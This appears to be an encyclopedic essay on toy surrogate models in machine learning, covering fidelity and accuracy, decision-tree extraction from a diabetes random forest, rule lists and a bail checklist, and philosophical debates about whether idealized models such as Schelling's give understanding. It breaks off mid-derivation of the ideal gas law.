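# Toy surrogate models: whether a simplified model of an opaque machine learning system lets people understand it

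## Opaque models, surrogate models and the question of understanding

In machine learning, a surrogate model is a simple model fitted to a complicated one so that it gives nearly the same outputs and people can study it instead. Complicated models now inform medical diagnoses and bail decisions, and often nobody, including the people who built them, can follow how such a model reaches a result. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), the philosopher Andrés Páez named the simplest surrogates "toy surrogate models" and asked what kind of understanding a person gains from one.

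In one of his examples, from *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani, Kim and Bastani trained a random forest, a type of machine learning model, to sort patients into high and low risk of type II diabetes. It used 384 items of information about each patient, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and age. They then fitted a decision tree with 31 nodes to the forest's outputs. The forest is far too big to take in, but the tree fits on a page, and a reader can trace how it classifies a given patient.

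Suppose a hospital acts on the forest's predictions, and a nurse there memorizes the tree. For any patient, she can give the tree's prediction and name the changes in the patient's record that would reverse it. She certainly understands the tree, but it is much less clear what she understands about the forest.

### What the models are

A model in this sense is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an output. Each item in the description, such as a patient's age or whether she smokes, is a feature. A model whose output is one of a fixed set of labels, such as "high risk" and "low risk", is a classifier. A developer picks a general form with many adjustable parts, and a training algorithm adjusts the parts until the outputs fit the known answers for a collection of past cases. The developer can then run the trained model on new cases.

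Decision trees are about the easiest trained models to draw. Each internal node holds a condition $x_i \le t$, where $x_i$ is the value of a single feature and $t$ is a threshold (age at most 50, for instance). A patient goes down one branch if the condition is met and the other if it isn't, until the path ends at a leaf, which holds a label. The conditions along a path are joined by "and", so each leaf gives a readable rule, such as "if the patient is over 50, has high cholesterol and has none of several other diagnoses, then the risk is high".

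A random forest is a large collection of such trees. The training algorithm grows each tree from a different random sample of the data, and the forest outputs the label that most of the trees give. Single trees tend to pick up chance patterns among the patients in the training data, and combining many trees averages these out. A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and a large network has billions of them.

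Every part of the forest is a decision tree, which the nurse can read, but there are too many trees for her to follow. Size can also make other supposedly readable models hard to understand. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), endorses the observation that a deep enough tree, or a long enough list of if-then rules, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Whether people can read a model therefore depends at least as much on its size as on its type.

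### What makes a model opaque

A model is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Burrell distinguishes three reasons for this: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical training, and the nature and scale of machine learning algorithms.

All of these could apply to the diabetes forest. A firm that sold it might keep it as a trade secret, and disclosure would cure that. The nurse might have the complete file and be unable to read it, and a course in programming would cure that, at least in principle. The developer has the file and the training, and still cannot hold all those trees in mind at once and see what they jointly do. Neither disclosure nor education helps here. Surrogates are mainly a response to this last difficulty, complexity. They do something for the untrained nurse as well, since a short tree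 requires no programming. They can even get around secrecy to some extent, because the method of Bastani and colleagues requires only the ability to run the forest on chosen inputs and observe the outputs. (A firm that guards its model may of course refuse that too.)

Philosophers usually start from a definition that Paul Humphreys devised for computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. A process can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another, and this can change over time. Which elements are relevant also varies. Humphreys's example is a step in a mathematical proof, which one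 reader needs and another finds too trivial to state. Under the basic definition, a single unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees.

Surrogates do not remove opacity as Humphreys defines it. The nurse who has mastered the 31-node tree knows roughly which patients the forest places in which group, but she knows none of its branching conditions or the other steps it takes to place them. If the tree helps her understand the forest, that understanding must be compatible with opacity. Páez accepts this. He aims to grasp what the model does with its inputs, and gives up on breaking the computation into steps that a person could check one by one.

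### What a surrogate is

The complicated model is called the target model, written $f$. The surrogate, written $M$, is a second model that gives the same or nearly the same output as $f$ for an input $x$, so that $M(x) \approx f(x)$. To build one, a developer runs $f$ on many inputs and trains $M$ on the outputs as though they were the correct answers. Researchers often call $f$ the teacher and $M$ the student. The resulting explanation is post hoc, meaning that it comes after $f$ is trained and does not change $f$.

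Because $M$ learns from $f$ and never from the patients' actual diagnoses, there are two scores to keep apart. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate agrees with the target model. Accuracy is the share on which a model agrees with the facts. For $n$ test patients, where $y_i$ is the true condition of patient $i$ and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false:

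$$\text{fidelity of } M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}[M(x_i)=f(x_i)] \qquad \text{accuracy of } f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

A surrogate that usually agrees with a model can be either less or more accurate than that model. Suppose that a forest is right about 80 patients in 100 and that a tree agrees with the forest on 90 of them. If all ten disagreements fall on patients whom the forest got right, the tree is right about only 70. If all ten fall on the forest's mistakes, the tree is right about 90, but this extra accuracy doesn't make it a better explanation of the forest. In a companion paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani and colleagues state that a closer approximation of $f$ is a better interpretation of $f$, even when $f$ performs badly. A faithful surrogate of a bad forest ought to reproduce the forest's errors, since users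 most need to find out about those.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested. A tree that agrees with the forest on 95% of one hospital's patients may agree less often on another's. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this empirical fidelity with the stricter standard of exact equivalence, which requires the two models to give the same output for every input in the domain of interest. Perfect agreement on a few hundred test patients is far from enough to establish exact equivalence.

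A surrogate can cover more or less ground. The diabetes tree is a global explanation, because it covers the forest's behaviour over all its inputs. A local explanation covers a single output and inputs close to it. LIME, a widely used method, produces local surrogates: it takes one case, generates variations on it, and fits a simple model to the target's outputs for those variations. A patient who wants to know why the forest put her in the high-risk group might be content with that. But, as Burkart and Huber note in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), a local surrogate is valid only near the prediction in question, so the next patient needs a new one. Bastani and colleagues give this as their reason for going global. Someone who relies on local explanations has to check every prediction separately, whereas a data scientist can inspect one tree and look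 for faults in the whole model. (Writers on the subject often say "post hoc" when they mean "local". A global surrogate is post hoc as well.)

### Three things that resemble a surrogate

A surrogate is most likely to be confused with a simple model trained directly on the data. A developer could skip the forest and grow a small tree from the patients' actual diagnoses. That tree might look just like the surrogate, with the same kinds of conditions and the same labels, but it would be an alternative to the forest and would carry information about patients, while the surrogate carries information about the forest.

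Páez himself is not strict about this. Of his three main examples, only the diabetes tree is strictly a surrogate. The others are a list of if-then rules for stroke risk and a checklist for deciding which defendants to release before trial, based only on age and past failures to appear in court. Both were trained on records of past cases and compared with random forests as competitors. Páez allows for rules mined from the data as well as rules extracted from a model, but the difference matters for his question. When there are two labels, two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on as many as 40% of cases, if their mistakes never overlap. A checklist that matches a forest's accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to what the forest does, even if it is useful to a judge.

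Engineers use the word "surrogate" in yet another sense. A detailed simulation of airflow can take a great deal of computation, so they train a faster model, called an emulator, on the results of a limited number of runs and use it in place of further runs. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, explicitly distinguish emulators from the simplified proxies of explainable machine learning. Emulators are built for speed and don't have to be understandable. Palar and colleagues observe that they inherit the opacity of the simulation and often make it worse.

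Distillation trains a small student model on the outputs of a large teacher. Explanatory surrogates are produced in the same way, but a distilled student can be any sort of model. Páez mentions researchers who compressed a neural network with many layers into one with few. The student needed less computation but was still a black box, so high fidelity does not guarantee that people can understand the resulting model.

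### What makes a surrogate a toy

Toy surrogate models are named after the toy models of science, which are extremely simple and heavily idealized representations of a phenomenon. Like any surrogate, a toy surrogate must approximate its target reasonably well. Páez adds two requirements, both about the people who will use it.

A surrogate model's features must stand for things that the people it is meant to help recognise. Age and smoking easily meet this requirement. A hospital administrator recognises the diagnosis code 272.4, but a patient needs it translated as "unspecified hyperlipidemia", a form of high cholesterol, and may need that term explained too. The brightness of one pixel in an X-ray means nothing to anyone, so a decision tree with pixel values at its nodes would not help people understand the system, however short the tree was. Páez acknowledges that this requirement excludes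 a great many machine learning systems, and he restricts his account to models with features that people can interpret.

The other requirement is that user tests confirm that people can understand the surrogate. Trees grow quickly as one adds levels, and no formula gives the size at which a tree stops being a toy. Páez concludes that only user studies can settle whether a surrogate is simple enough, and that a surrogate without them does not qualify. Bastani and colleagues tested the diabetes tree on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, so it arguably qualifies for people like them. Their study does not show whether patients or the nurse could understand it. This makes the tree a less secure example than it looks, because Páez means toy surrogates above all for non-experts. Evidence of this kind is scarce in the wider field too. Páez cites a 2021 survey by Keane and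 colleagues of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the output to change. Only 36 of the papers included user studies.

### The questions about understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether the nurse really understands the forest. The forest does not work the way the tree does, and some philosophers hold that a false account of a thing cannot make anyone understand it. On their view, she may understand the tree perfectly and only think she understands the forest. Páez thinks she can still understand the forest if the tree enables her to use the forest and reason about it successfully.

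Even if he is right, it is unclear whether her understanding resembles what a scientist gets from a toy model. A toy model of a gas represents the gas itself, just as a detailed model does, whereas the tree represents the forest, which is the only one of the two that represents patients. Someone who learns from the tree that high cholesterol raises the forest's risk rating has learned something about a piece of software, and needs a further argument to draw a conclusion about diabetes.

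Some target models may be too large for any tree to serve as a global surrogate that is both small enough to master and close enough to trust. The diabetes tree has 31 nodes, while the forest draws on 384 features. The two will disagree about some patients, and a single fidelity score does not identify which ones. Adding nodes can bring the tree closer to the forest, but each one also makes the tree harder to learn, and past some size it is no longer a toy model.

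## How a simple surrogate is built and scored

To build a surrogate, a developer first chooses a population of inputs. She runs the target model on inputs from that population, fits a simple model to the outputs, and measures the simple model's fidelity to the target on inputs she did not use for fitting.

Suppose a lender's opaque model, $f$, approves applicants only if they have high income and low debt. An auditor does not know this, but she can submit applications and see the decisions. She submits 1,000 and arrives at the surrogate $M$, "approve if income is high".

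| Applicants | Number | Lender's model $f$ | Surrogate $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 450 | approve | approve |
| High income, high debt | 50 | refuse | approve |
| Low income, low debt | 50 | refuse | refuse |
| Low income, high debt | 450 | refuse | refuse |

The two models agree on 950 of 1,000 applicants, so the fidelity of $M$ is 95%. (The rule "approve if debt is low" would score the same.) Whether 95% is good depends on how a trivial rule would score. A rule that refuses everybody agrees with $f$ on 550 applicants, or 55%, so $M$ does far better. But if the lender approved only 50 applicants in 1,000, refusing everybody would also have a fidelity of 95%, even though that rule doesn't explain the lender's model.

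The auditor scored $M$ on the same applicants she used to find it, which does little harm because a rule with one condition has little room to fit chance patterns. A tree with enough leaves, however, can reproduce every output in its training data and still differ from $f$ on the next applicant, so developers hold back fresh inputs for scoring. A small test set still gives only a rough estimate. With 174 test inputs, an observed fidelity of 95% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

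As in the earlier case of the forest and the tree, the surrogate's accuracy depends on whether the disagreements fall on the target's mistakes. If the lender's model is 90% accurate, the surrogate's accuracy lies between 85% and 95%. In general:

$$\text{accuracy}(f) - (1-\text{fidelity}) \;\le\; \text{accuracy}(M) \;\le\; \text{accuracy}(f) + (1-\text{fidelity})$$

The auditor can measure fidelity from the lender's decisions alone. Accuracy is harder to measure, because nobody observes whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

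### Fidelity under a limit on size

If fidelity were all that mattered, the best surrogate for $f$ would be $f$ itself. The developer therefore limits the size of the surrogate and looks for the most faithful model within the limit:

$$\min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \; \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}\,[M(x) \neq f(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{size}(M) \le k$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the family of models she will consider, such as decision trees, $\mathcal{P}$ is the population of inputs, and $k$ is the largest size she will accept. For the lender, if size is the number of conditions, the best achievable fidelity is 95% at $k=1$ and 100% at $k=2$. She can also replace the limit with a penalty $\lambda \cdot \text{size}(M)$ added to the disagreement, where a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes both the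 limit and the penalty for simple models trained directly on data, and classifies the resulting problems as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time.

Most tree-building programs therefore don't solve the problem exactly. They work greedily: they pick the single most useful split, then the next, and never go back to revise an earlier one. A common measure of usefulness is the drop in Gini impurity. If $C$ is the set of conditions on the path to a leaf, the impurity there is

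$$H(C) = \Big(1 - \sum_{y} \Pr[f(x)=y \mid C]^2\Big)\cdot \Pr[C]$$

and the gain from a split is the impurity of the leaf minus the impurities of the two leaves that replace it. Impurity is zero when every input at a leaf gets the same output from $f$.

In the lender's case, $f$ approves 45% of all applicants, so the impurity before any split is $1 - 0.45^2 - 0.55^2 = 0.495$. Splitting on income puts 500 applicants on each side. $f$ refuses everyone on the low-income side, so that side has zero impurity. $f$ approves 90% of the high-income side, which contributes $(1 - 0.9^2 - 0.1^2) \times 0.5 = 0.09$ to the impurity after the split. The gain is therefore $0.495 - 0.09 = 0.405$. Splitting the high-income side on debt removes the remaining 0.09, and the tree then matches $f$ exactly.

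The greedy method can also fail on a simple target. Suppose a lender approves people with exactly one of the two advantages, and all four groups are the same size. Splitting on either income or debt leaves half approvals and half refusals on each side, the same mix as before the split. Neither split has any gain, so a greedy program that stops at zero gain returns a single leaf with a fidelity of 50%, although a tree with three conditions would match every decision.

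### Extracting a tree from the target model

Tree-building programs also run out of data. Bastani and colleagues had 404 patients for training in their diabetes study. A binary tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so each leaf would hold about 25 patients on average, and some far fewer. Splits chosen from so few cases often reflect chance. A model trained on diagnoses can only be improved in this respect by adding more patients, but a surrogate's training labels come from $f$, which can label any input the developer makes up.

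Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik exploited this in TREPAN, an algorithm they published in 1996 to extract trees from neural networks. If too few examples have reached a node, TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to it and uses the network to label them before choosing a split. It prioritizes the node where a split could add the most fidelity, which it estimates by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the node by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. Its splits can take the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold", which keeps the tree short but makes each node harder to read.

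The algorithm in Bastani and colleagues follows the same general plan, with one plain condition at each node and a different way of generating inputs:

1. Estimate the population $\mathcal{P}$ from the training inputs.
2. Start with a tree that is a single leaf, labelled with the output that $f$ gives most often.
3. For each leaf, draw $n$ new inputs from the part of $\mathcal{P}$ that reaches it, run $f$ on them, and find the split with the highest gain.
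4. Split the leaf whose best split has the highest gain of all, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the tree reaches size $k$.

One way to carry out step 3 is to draw inputs from the whole population and discard those that end up at other leaves, as the older "born-again trees" method of Breiman and Shang does. This becomes impractical deep in the tree, where few inputs reach any given leaf. If one input in a thousand reaches a leaf, collecting 1,000 usable inputs takes about a million draws.

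Bastani and colleagues avoid the waste through the form they choose for $\mathcal{P}$. It is a mixture of Gaussians, in effect a weighted set of bell-shaped clusters of patients, and within each cluster the features vary independently. The conditions on the path to a leaf confine each feature $x_i$ to an interval from $s_i$ to $t_i$ (either end may be infinite). Because of the independence, the probability that a patient from cluster $j$ satisfies all the conditions is a simple product, and the algorithm can pick a cluster with a probability proportional to

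$$w_j \prod_{i} \Pr[\,s_i \le x_i \le t_i \mid \text{cluster } j\,]$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of cluster $j$, and each factor is the area under one feature's bell curve between the two ends of its interval. The algorithm then draws each feature from a bell curve cut off at the ends of the interval, so every draw reaches the intended leaf.

The drawback is that many of the patients are invented. Treating features as independent within clusters can produce combinations of diagnoses and prescriptions that no real patient has, so the tree partly summarizes what $f$ does with people who don't exist. Using more clusters reduces the problem, and Bastani and colleagues name more expressive input distributions as future work.

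They also prove that, with a large enough $n$, the extracted tree agrees with the tree that the greedy procedure would build from unlimited data, on as large a share of $\mathcal{P}$ and with as high a probability as desired. This protects the tree against sampling noise but does not guarantee that it is close to $f$, since the ideal greedy tree of that size may itself approximate $f$ poorly, as with the second lender. *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a longer manuscript by Bastani, Bastani and Kim, guarantees exact agreement with $f$ for yes-or-no features, but the tree has to be one level deeper than the number of features. With 382 features, such a tree could have about $10^{115}$ leaves.

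Sampling noise does not disappear in practice either. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and counted how often two of them had the same condition at the same position. With 2,000 sampled inputs per split, the conditions matched 52% of the time, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000, they matched 67% of the time, compared with 25%. The trees in the main diabetes experiments used 1,000 sampled inputs per split. Two trees with different conditions can still give mostly the same outputs, but a reader who takes each node as a fact about the forest should know that another run might have put a different condition there.

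### The diabetes results

The diabetes data came from the electronic records of 578 patients of one healthcare provider, with 404 used for training and 174 for testing. Only 11.8% had diabetes, so Bastani and colleagues balanced the training set before training the forest.

They scored the forest with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged patients who really have the condition with the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. The forest's F1 score on real diagnoses was 0.24. If 11.8% of the test patients had diabetes, a rule that flagged every patient would score about 0.21. The longer manuscript reports a better-looking result, an AUC of 0.84, for a forest trained on the same provider's patients. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk score than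 a randomly chosen patient without it. The two results are compatible because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, while F1 also depends on the cutoff between high and low risk. Still, the tree that Páez uses as an example explains a forest whose yes-or-no predictions were not very good.

As a surrogate, the tree only has to match the forest. Bastani and colleagues also measured this match with F1, treating the forest's outputs on the held-out patients as the correct labels, and took the median over 20 random splits of the data. They report this fidelity only as a curve against tree size. At every size they tried, the curve is higher than those for born-again trees and for CART, a standard tree-building program that they ran only on the forest's outputs for the training patients. The 31-node tree also had much higher fidelity than a rule list.

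Their companion paper gives exact figures for other target models. All the trees have 31 nodes, and the last column is for CART.

| Target model and measure | Target on real outcomes | Extracted tree on real outcomes | Extracted tree's fidelity | CART tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, forest (F1) | 0.966 | 0.942 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Wine origin, forest (F1) | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.890 |
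| Wine origin, neural network (F1) | 0.795 | 0.755 | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| Pole balancing, controller | reward 200 | reward 190 | 86.8% | 83.8% |

The wine network was a mediocre classifier, and the tree, which copied it fairly well, was mediocre too. The target in the last row is a program that pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The two trees differ in fidelity by only three percentage points, but when Bastani and colleagues let them control the cart, the extracted tree earned a reward of 190 and the CART tree 35.6. Presumably the CART tree disagreed with the controller in the few situations where a wrong push topples the pole. A fidelity score counts every disagreement equally, which is badly misleading for some purposes.

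Bastani and colleagues also tested whether extracted trees reveal faults in a target model. They trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would recur within 24 months, and deliberately left in the time until recurrence, a feature that gives the answer away. They then extracted a seven-node tree from each of ten forests, trained on different random divisions of the data. The feature appeared in all ten trees, where a reader could spot it, and was the first condition in six.

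Extracted trees are more likely to miss weaker influences. In another test, forests predicted students' grades on a 20-point scale, with gender among the features. Gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees, at the fourth or fifth level. The average difference between predictions for male and female students was 0.49 points in the forests behind those seven trees and 0.25 in the other three. A feature that appears in a faithful tree probably matters to the target, but a feature's absence shows at most that it matters less than the features that appear.

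### The stroke lists and the bail checklist

Páez's other two examples, the stroke rules and the bail checklist, are not strictly surrogates, because their makers trained them on records of past cases. The details of that training show what would be needed to use them as surrogates.

The stroke rules come from Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*. The data cover 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, of whom 1,786 had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. Each training example pairs a patient's medical history with whether the patient had a stroke in that year. The program first collects more than 2,000 candidate conditions of at most two items each, such as "hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and age over 60". It then searches for ordered lists of these conditions that fit the data,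 favoring short lists. One resulting list gives a stroke risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 with hemiplegia and 47.8% to the remaining patients with a cerebrovascular disorder. The risks continue down to 4.6% or 8.7%, depending on age, for patients whom no earlier rule covers.

A random forest trained on the same stroke data had an AUC of 0.774, compared with 0.756 for the short lists and 0.721 for CHADS₂, a five-factor score that doctors already used.

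One passage in the paper comes close to surrogate use. The method produces a collection of plausible lists, and a prediction that averages over all of them is slightly better (0.775) but no longer readable. Letham and colleagues suggest that one could predict with the full collection and show the user a few single lists as example explanations. A short list would then stand in for an opaque model, but it would be sampled from that model rather than fitted to imitate its outputs.

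The bail checklist was built in a similar way. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, worked from 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences charged by a large urban prosecutor's office. Using the defendants whom judges had released without bail, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict failure to appear in court from only age band and number of past failures to appear. They then rescaled the coefficients so that the largest was 10 and rounded them to whole numbers. A 22-year-old defendant with one past failure to appear gets 6 points for age and 6 for the failure, a total of 12. With a cut-off of 10.5, the checklist would require bail from him. A 35-year-old with the same record gets 2 plus 6, a total of 8, and would be released without bail.

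As a benchmark, Jung and colleagues trained a random forest with 1,000 trees and 64 features on the same court records. The checklist did almost as well as the forest at every cut-off. By their estimate, releasing everyone below 10.5 points would free 84% of defendants, compared with the 69% whom judges released, and the rate of failure to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. These are estimates because the records don't show what the detained defendants would have done if released.

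Bastani and colleagues also distinguish these two models from surrogates, citing both as work on models that are interpretable in their own right rather than on extracting an explanation from a complex model.

Whether $M(x) \approx f(x)$ holds does not depend on where $M$ comes from, though. If someone ran the finished checklist and the forest on the same defendants and the two agreed on 95% of them, the checklist could serve as a surrogate for the forest. Jung and colleagues' comparison cannot establish how often the two agree, because it concerns overall rates of release and of failure to appear. Two rules that each release 84% of defendants can disagree about as many as 32% of them. Two models trained on the same records would probably agree on many defendants, but measuring how many requires a fidelity score.

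It would also be easy to build real surrogates of both kinds. Bastani, Bastani and Kim trained rule lists on the diabetes forest's outputs to compare with their tree, and a developer could fit Jung's regression to a forest's decisions instead of the court records. Páez's points about short rule lists and checklists can therefore apply to surrogates in those forms. The published models he cites are instead evidence that a model short enough to memorize can sometimes predict strokes or missed court dates nearly as well as a forest can.

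## Toy models in science, and whether false models give understanding

Páez named toy surrogate models after the toy models used in science. One of the best known is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation. Two kinds of pieces, representing two groups of people, sit on a checkerboard with some empty squares. In a common version, a piece stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition.

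The diagram below shows how this works on a street with seven houses on each side. A and B are households from the two groups, and a dot is an empty house. A household's neighbours are those next door, opposite and diagonally opposite. The discontented household furthest to the left moves first.

```
Start            A B A B . A B
                 B A . B A B A

After 1 move     A . A B . A B
                 B A B B A B A

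After 3 moves    A A . B B A B
                 . A B B A B A

After 5 moves    A A A B B . B
                 A A B B . B A
```

At the start, the second household on the upper side, a B, has four neighbours, and only one of them (25%) is a B, so it moves diagonally across the street to an empty house where two of its four neighbours are Bs. The B in the lower left corner had been content, but this move takes away its only B neighbour, so it moves too. After five moves, the average share of like neighbours has doubled from 33% to 67%. Two of the five households that moved had been content at the start. The A in the lower right corner now wants to leave too, but no empty house would suit it.

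Every household in the street would have accepted 70% of its neighbours being from the other group, and the groups separated anyway. Schelling took this to explain how segregation can arise among people who have no strongly racist attitudes and might even prefer a mixed city. But the model misdescribes any real city in almost every detail. Its people always know how many neighbours of each group they have, and they can move whenever they like at no cost. Income and education don't affect where they live. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) point out in *Idealizations and Understanding* that Baltimore's segregation partly results from laws that explicitly prohibited integration, and the model contains no laws.

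The Ising model is a similar simplification in physics. It is a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, and neighbouring magnets have less energy when they point the same way. In a two-dimensional grid, heat keeps the directions mixed at high temperature, but below a critical temperature most of the magnets line up and the grid becomes magnetic.

In ecology, the Lotka–Volterra model describes a population of prey, $x$, and a population of predators, $y$, with two equations:

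$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax - bxy \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cxy - dy$$

The prey multiply at rate $a$ and die when they meet predators. The predators multiply by eating prey and die at rate $d$. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, with the predators peaking after the prey. The equations leave out weather, disease, age and the amount of grass.

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, call a model a toy if it is strongly idealized, contains very few explanatory factors and refers to some phenomenon. They distinguish Aristotelian idealization, which leaves something out, as when a model of a pendulum ignores the pendulum's colour, from Galilean idealization, which distorts something, as when an economist assumes perfectly rational buyers. Most toy models contain both. No sharp line separates toys from other models, since simplicity and idealization come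 in degrees.

### What toy models are about

Philosophers disagree about whether a toy model needs a target, meaning something in the world that it represents. The economist and philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that some toy models have none. They describe a possible state of affairs, which can make people less confident that something is impossible or necessary. The street above, for example, gives people a reason to doubt that segregation always requires strong prejudice, even though it resembles no real place.

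Michael Weisberg describes models that target a whole class of phenomena, such as parasitism, sexual reproduction or chemical bonding, rather than any one instance. The Ising model is an example. Hangleiter (2014), in *When scientists play*, notes that it represents both ferromagnetism and critical opalescence, the clouding of a fluid near its critical point. The materials involved are very different, but both undergo a phase transition.

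According to Páez, the most common view is that a toy model must represent a concrete target system. The Schelling model can also be used this way, for example to explain segregation in Chicago in the 1960s. It can therefore fit any of the three descriptions, and how much its falsehoods matter depends on how it is used. They don't weaken a refutation of the claim that segregation always requires strong prejudice, but they are a serious problem for an explanation of segregation in Chicago. *What are General Models About* criticizes philosophers for grouping such different uses under labels like "general models" and "toy models".

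### Models with and without a theory behind them

Reutlinger and colleagues think a toy model of a concrete phenomenon can give real understanding of it, depending partly on whether the model belongs to an established theory. They call a toy model embedded if it is a model of a well-confirmed general theory, and autonomous if it isn't.

Their example of an embedded model is a solar system that contains only the Sun and one planet. Newton's laws give the planet an orbit that is approximately an ellipse. The model is false because other planets also pull on this one, but the same laws can be used to correct it. An astronomer can add Jupiter, then Saturn, then the moons, and calculate how little the orbit changes. The theory thus justifies treating the simple model as approximately true.

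Schelling's model has no such theory behind it. Neither does a model of incomes that Drăgulescu and Yakovenko published in 2000, in which people exchange money much as gas molecules exchange energy when they collide. Two people are picked at random. They pool their money, and a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pool goes to one of them and the rest to the other:

$$m_i' = \varepsilon\,(m_i + m_j) \qquad m_j' = (1-\varepsilon)\,(m_i + m_j)$$

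If two people start with 30 and 70 and $\varepsilon$ happens to be 0.6, they end with 60 and 40. Repeating such exchanges across a large population produces a distribution with important features of the income distributions in many real economies. But statistical mechanics is well confirmed only for gases, not for economic exchange, and there is no established theory of economic life for adding back what the model leaves out, such as saving, expectations and exchanges among more than two people.

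Reutlinger and colleagues hold that a scientist understands a phenomenon by means of a model if the model explains the phenomenon and she grasps the model. They leave the nature of grasping to cognitive science, though it may involve picturing how the system behaves. They distinguish two kinds of understanding, based on two kinds of explanation. In a how-actually explanation, the explanatory assumptions are true or approximately true. For example, someone who grasps the one-planet model understands how the Earth actually comes to orbit as it does. A how-possibly explanation cites causes that could produce the phenomenon, whether or not they do. The Schelling model, for instance, lets someone who grasps it understand how segregation could come about.

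Reutlinger and colleagues consider three ways to resist that verdict on the Schelling model by showing that its idealizations are compatible with the truth requirement. The first is to correct the model step by step, as with the planets, which works best when there is a theory to guide the corrections. The second is to read each idealization as a true claim that some factor is irrelevant, but it is far from clear that income is irrelevant to where people live. The third is to read the model as describing what effect people's preferences would have without other causes. That description might be true, but applying it to a real city requires knowing how preferences combine with income, laws and other causes. Sociologists have nothing for the causes of segregation comparable to the laws physicists use to combine forces.

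Reutlinger and colleagues conclude from this only that some autonomous models don't give how-actually understanding. They also defend how-possibly understanding against Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who in their view dismiss it too quickly as mere intelligibility. Scientists sometimes want to know what is possible. How-possibly models also help students see the idea behind a solution quickly, and they can lead to better models. For example, a later version of the income model lets people save part of their money, and it fits the data more closely.

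More realism can also reduce understanding. Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people, whose ages, marital status and work histories came from demographic records. Like Schelling's model, it is autonomous, but it represents its target much more closely. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that any researcher could grasp it, and by their definition a model can't give understanding unless someone grasps it.

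### Reading a model with a key

Nguyen (2020), in *It's not a game*, rejects the assumption made so far that a toy model misrepresents its target. He argues that a model can represent its target accurately without being similar to it, because what the model represents depends on an interpretation, which works like the key of a map. Subway maps show the lines as straight, but this doesn't mislead passengers about the tunnels, because they know the map is only meant to show the order of the stations and where to change trains.

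On Schelling's board, weak preferences almost always lead to segregation. The key translates this result into the claim that a city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour is susceptible to segregation. This claim is more cautious and less precise, and it can be true of Chicago even if residents there know little about their neighbours and can't afford to move, and even if other causes completely override the susceptibility. Nguyen finds it plausible that toy models read this way provide how-actually explanations.

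That last step does not seem to follow. A dry forest is susceptible to fire from lightning, but that susceptibility does not explain a fire started by an arsonist. Likewise, Chicago might be susceptible to segregation through weak preferences but actually be segregated because of housing discrimination, or because of preferences much stronger than Schelling's 30%. Surveys have found that many American residents want their own group to be in the majority around them. So the key can make Schelling's model accurate without making it explain how any particular city became segregated.

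Someone with enough freedom in choosing the key could turn almost any false model into a true one after the fact. The map reader can check the order of the stations by taking the train. Nguyen's reading of Schelling needs a similar way to check whether the susceptibility is real.

### The ideal gas and the dispute over truth

Philosophers call understanding factive if what a person grasps must be true for her to understand. The ideal gas law makes a good test of this requirement, because physicists know exactly what is false in its derivation and how much difference the falsehood makes. The law is $PV = NkT$, where $P$ is the pressure of a gas, $V$ its volume, $N$ the number of particles, $T$ the temperature and $k$ a constant. Sullivan and Khalifa derive it from statistical mechanics in three steps:

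$$Z = \sum e^{-E/kT} \qquad\quad Z = V^N f(T)^N \qquad\quad PV = VkT\,\frac{d \ln Z}{dV} = NkT$$

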